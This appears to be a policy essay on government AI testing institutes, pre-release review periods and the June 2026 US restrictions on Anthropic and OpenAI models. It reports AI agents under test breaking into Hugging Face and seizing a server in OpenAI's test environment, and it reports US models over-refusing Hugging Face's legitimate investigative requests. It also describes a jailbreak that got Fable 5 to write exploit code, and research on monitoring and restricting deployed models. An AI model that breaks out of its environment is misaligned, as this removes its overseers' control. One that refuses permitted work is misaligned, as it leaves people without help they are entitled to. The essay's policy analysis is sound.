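Neither institute can match the companies' pay. AISI pays at most £145,000 below senior level, and many of its staff gave up packages worth millions for what some call a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to leave, perhaps for a company whose models they have tested. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Requiring all staff to sell such stakes would make hiring even harder.

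Computing power is another constraint. Before it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated attacks against the model's safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that exercise alone would cost 7% of CAISI's annual allocation. Testers who want to run a model on their own machines also need computers secure enough to hold its weights, because every extra copy is another that could be stolen. Senator Warner's first bill would have developers hand the weights to the NSA, and King & Spalding advise developers to prepare to transfer them securely.

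Fairly little money would solve some of these problems. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs up to $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about a day and a half. The president's 2027 budget request was $27 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

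Money would not end the institutes' dependence on the companies they test. No law obliges a developer to give either institute a model before release. CAISI relies on agreements, and it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises government testers earlier access, Anthropic staff to work alongside them and a "significant compute allocation". This is generous, but it means the company being tested would lend its testers staff and computing power. A law could compel access to a model, but officials would still need the developer's engineers to explain how it works.

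### What a 45-day wait would have done

Warner's second bill would give a federal board access to a model 45 days before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, on 7 August, that the model might be Critical. If it had given officials access on the day of the warning, a compulsory 45-day wait would have delayed the release by only 18 days.

| Length of the wait | Earliest release of Astra | Extra delay |
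|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Warner's first bill) | 28 August | None |
| 30 days (the most that Trump's June order allows) | 6 September | 3 days |
| 45 days (Warner's second bill) | 21 September | 18 days |

The delay depends heavily on when the 45 days start. If OpenAI had given testers access only when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, a 45-day rule would have delayed Astra until 16 October, 43 days after the actual release. A developer under such a rule would have good reason to bring testers in early.

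Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, which had three days with Astra, could have used another 18 days. But on release day OpenAI already had AISI's early counts of supply-chain attacks, and it released the model anyway. Extra time would have changed the outcome only if the fuller results had persuaded OpenAI, or if someone else had been able to act on them.

A tester also needs to have hard tests ready in advance. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range. Its 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra took a median of about 43 hours each, so they would have taken roughly 20 days even if run one after another. Forty-five days is therefore plenty of time to run a finished test but far too little to build one, which is an argument for funding testers permanently.

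How much a delay hurts defenders depends on whether they have to wait too. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first. If a rule had made them wait as well, they would have lost 18 days of work. For open-source software the loss might have been small, because maintainers already had more reported flaws than they could fix. It would have mattered more to a well-staffed organisation such as Mozilla.

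The same rule could have done more harm in the spring. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a 45-day wait starting that day would have ended on 22 May. By then, Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. If the wait had applied to the partners, they would have been only starting that work. An attacker could download a comparable model about seven months after the announcement, so the wait would have used up around a fifth of the defenders' head start.

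A restriction on Anthropic alone would have secured less than 45 days of exclusive control over the capability. AISI published comparable results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after 23 days. For the remaining 22 days, the restriction would have withheld little that OpenAI could not supply, whereas a law would have bound both companies.

Legislators could avoid most of the harm from a testing delay by giving approved defenders access to a model on the same day as the government's testers. The delay would then affect ordinary customers and the developer's revenue. Trump's June order instead gives the government access first, for up to 30 days. Testers may not need that long to produce initial results, since AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

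### When officials stepped in without a licensing law

In June 2026 the US government restricted two leading models, although Congress had never given it a general power to approve releases. The first order, a Commerce Department export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reached Anthropic on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic also cut off its American users because it could not check nationality in real time.

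The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It later learned that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the exploit. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had strong reason to play the finding down.

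The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The public got a slightly safer model after more than two weeks without access.

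Riegler and colleagues treat the episode as a failure of measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much a jailbreak added to what other public models could already do. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, on which a finding scores 0 if an available tool can match it. Such a scale would at least have given officials and the company a common measure to argue about.

The second case began before the first had ended. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day and complied, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including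 cyber defenders. The company sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House decided.

OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI had tested it while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, but OpenAI agreed to the request while its main rival's best models were offline by government order, so it had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. It had also been discussing the release with officials since before that order, which suggests that fear was not its only motive.

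The review did not prevent an accident two days after the launch, when agents that OpenAI was testing, a few of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. As far as published accounts show, officials had examined the model's abilities, its safeguards and the list of people who would get it. They apparently did not examine OpenAI's test environment, although agents had already taken control of a server there in late June.

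### Independence from politics

CAISI had little influence over either decision. Transformer describes the Anthropic order as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A company with good contacts could thus start a process that took another company's product off the market.

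The government was also in an open dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly expressed disdain for the company. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards his old employer. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore the models, and OpenAI also faced a restriction that month. But the government had published no standard to compare the order with, so outsiders cannot rule out a political motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

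In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it had relied on and whether a company could rebut the evidence or appeal. In their letter, published by Sen. Warner's office, they warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. They also said that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused too many of its requests. The companies' own safeguards caused those refusals, though the senators suggest that fear of the government may make developers overcautious.

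CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. A joint assessment of a Chinese model by CAISI and AISI still appeared in July, but in November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Supporters think the change could bring the testers more influence and money, but it also puts them closer to the people most likely to want a particular result.

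AISI is close to its government too, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Ministers have had little reason to pressure AISI so far because it cannot block a model, but they would have more reason if it gained the power to halt releases.

### A government that also wants to hack

A state that tests models for hacking ability may want that ability for itself. The NSA defends American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and under the June order it can examine covered models before other trusted partners do. If the NSA used one of these models to find a zero-day in a common operating system, it could tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. There is no public evidence that it has kept a flaw found this way secret.

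An older case shows why it matters whether governments disclose the software flaws they find. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, but many organisations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted hospitals across England. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would have been exposed.

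CISA has the clearest interest in defence of any agency, but it is in a poor position to argue for disclosure. The Trump administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Institute for Progress found that CISA still lacked access to Mythos Preview weeks after its release.

Intelligence agencies know more than anyone else about how states attack, so leaving them out would mean losing that expertise. A civilian body could run the tests with their advice, and the law could require it to report any flaw it finds to the software's makers within a fixed time. The June order sets up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which could do part of this job. Britain has a milder form of the same conflict. AISI works with the security agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

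### What aviation and banking suggest

Regulators in other industries also know less than the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA therefore doesn't have to match Boeing's engineering staff, and commercial flying became very safe under this arrangement.

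The Boeing 737 MAX showed how government oversight can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had all the legal power it needed to refuse the design, but the staff who decided what pilots needed to know learned only after the first crash that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development.

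A licensing body for AI could easily repeat this mistake if it relied on developers' staff and computers and saw only the tests they chose to share. It would also have less time to learn, because an aircraft design stays in service for decades, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within three months. Still, the FAA's power was useful after the second crash, when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, although many other countries had grounded the plane first.

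Aviation also has a separate system, run by NASA, through which pilots and others can report mistakes in confidence. NASA cannot punish them. Senator Warner's first bill includes a voluntary AI incident system modelled on aviation's, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Such a system might have alerted outsiders to the June warning at OpenAI, if staff had trusted it.

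Just Security prefers a comparison with bank stress tests. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for an economic crisis, applies it to the largest US banks and publishes the results, which help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Every bank faces the same scenario, so officials would find it hard to single one out as they could in June 2026. The Fed still relies on figures that the banks supply, but its examiners follow the banks all year. Just Security's proposed version for AI would begin only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, so it would not cover internal tests.

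### How far a government's power extends

The European Union already has some power over American, Chinese and other foreign developers that sell in Europe. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model with systemic risk, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

American officials' power over American models extends beyond the United States. Their order of 12 June cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere within hours, including companies in allied countries that had no say in the decision. The officials had no comparable power over Chinese models.

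Technical controls have a similar limit. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while people are using it, and found that the technology behind fifteen of them was already in commercial use. For these ratings, Ansari assumed that the model's operator cooperates and that its users are not especially skilled. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

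Governments have more control over the hardware, because few companies make the most advanced chips and developers rent much of their computing power from a small number of cloud providers. Just Security suggests licensing large training runs and making access to the necessary computers depend on a risk assessment. A developer acting alone could not impose such conditions on its rivals. Officials could also work with cloud providers to find out who is running a model such as Kimi on hundreds of rented processors, but they would have no comparable way to watch a criminal group that runs it on its own machines.
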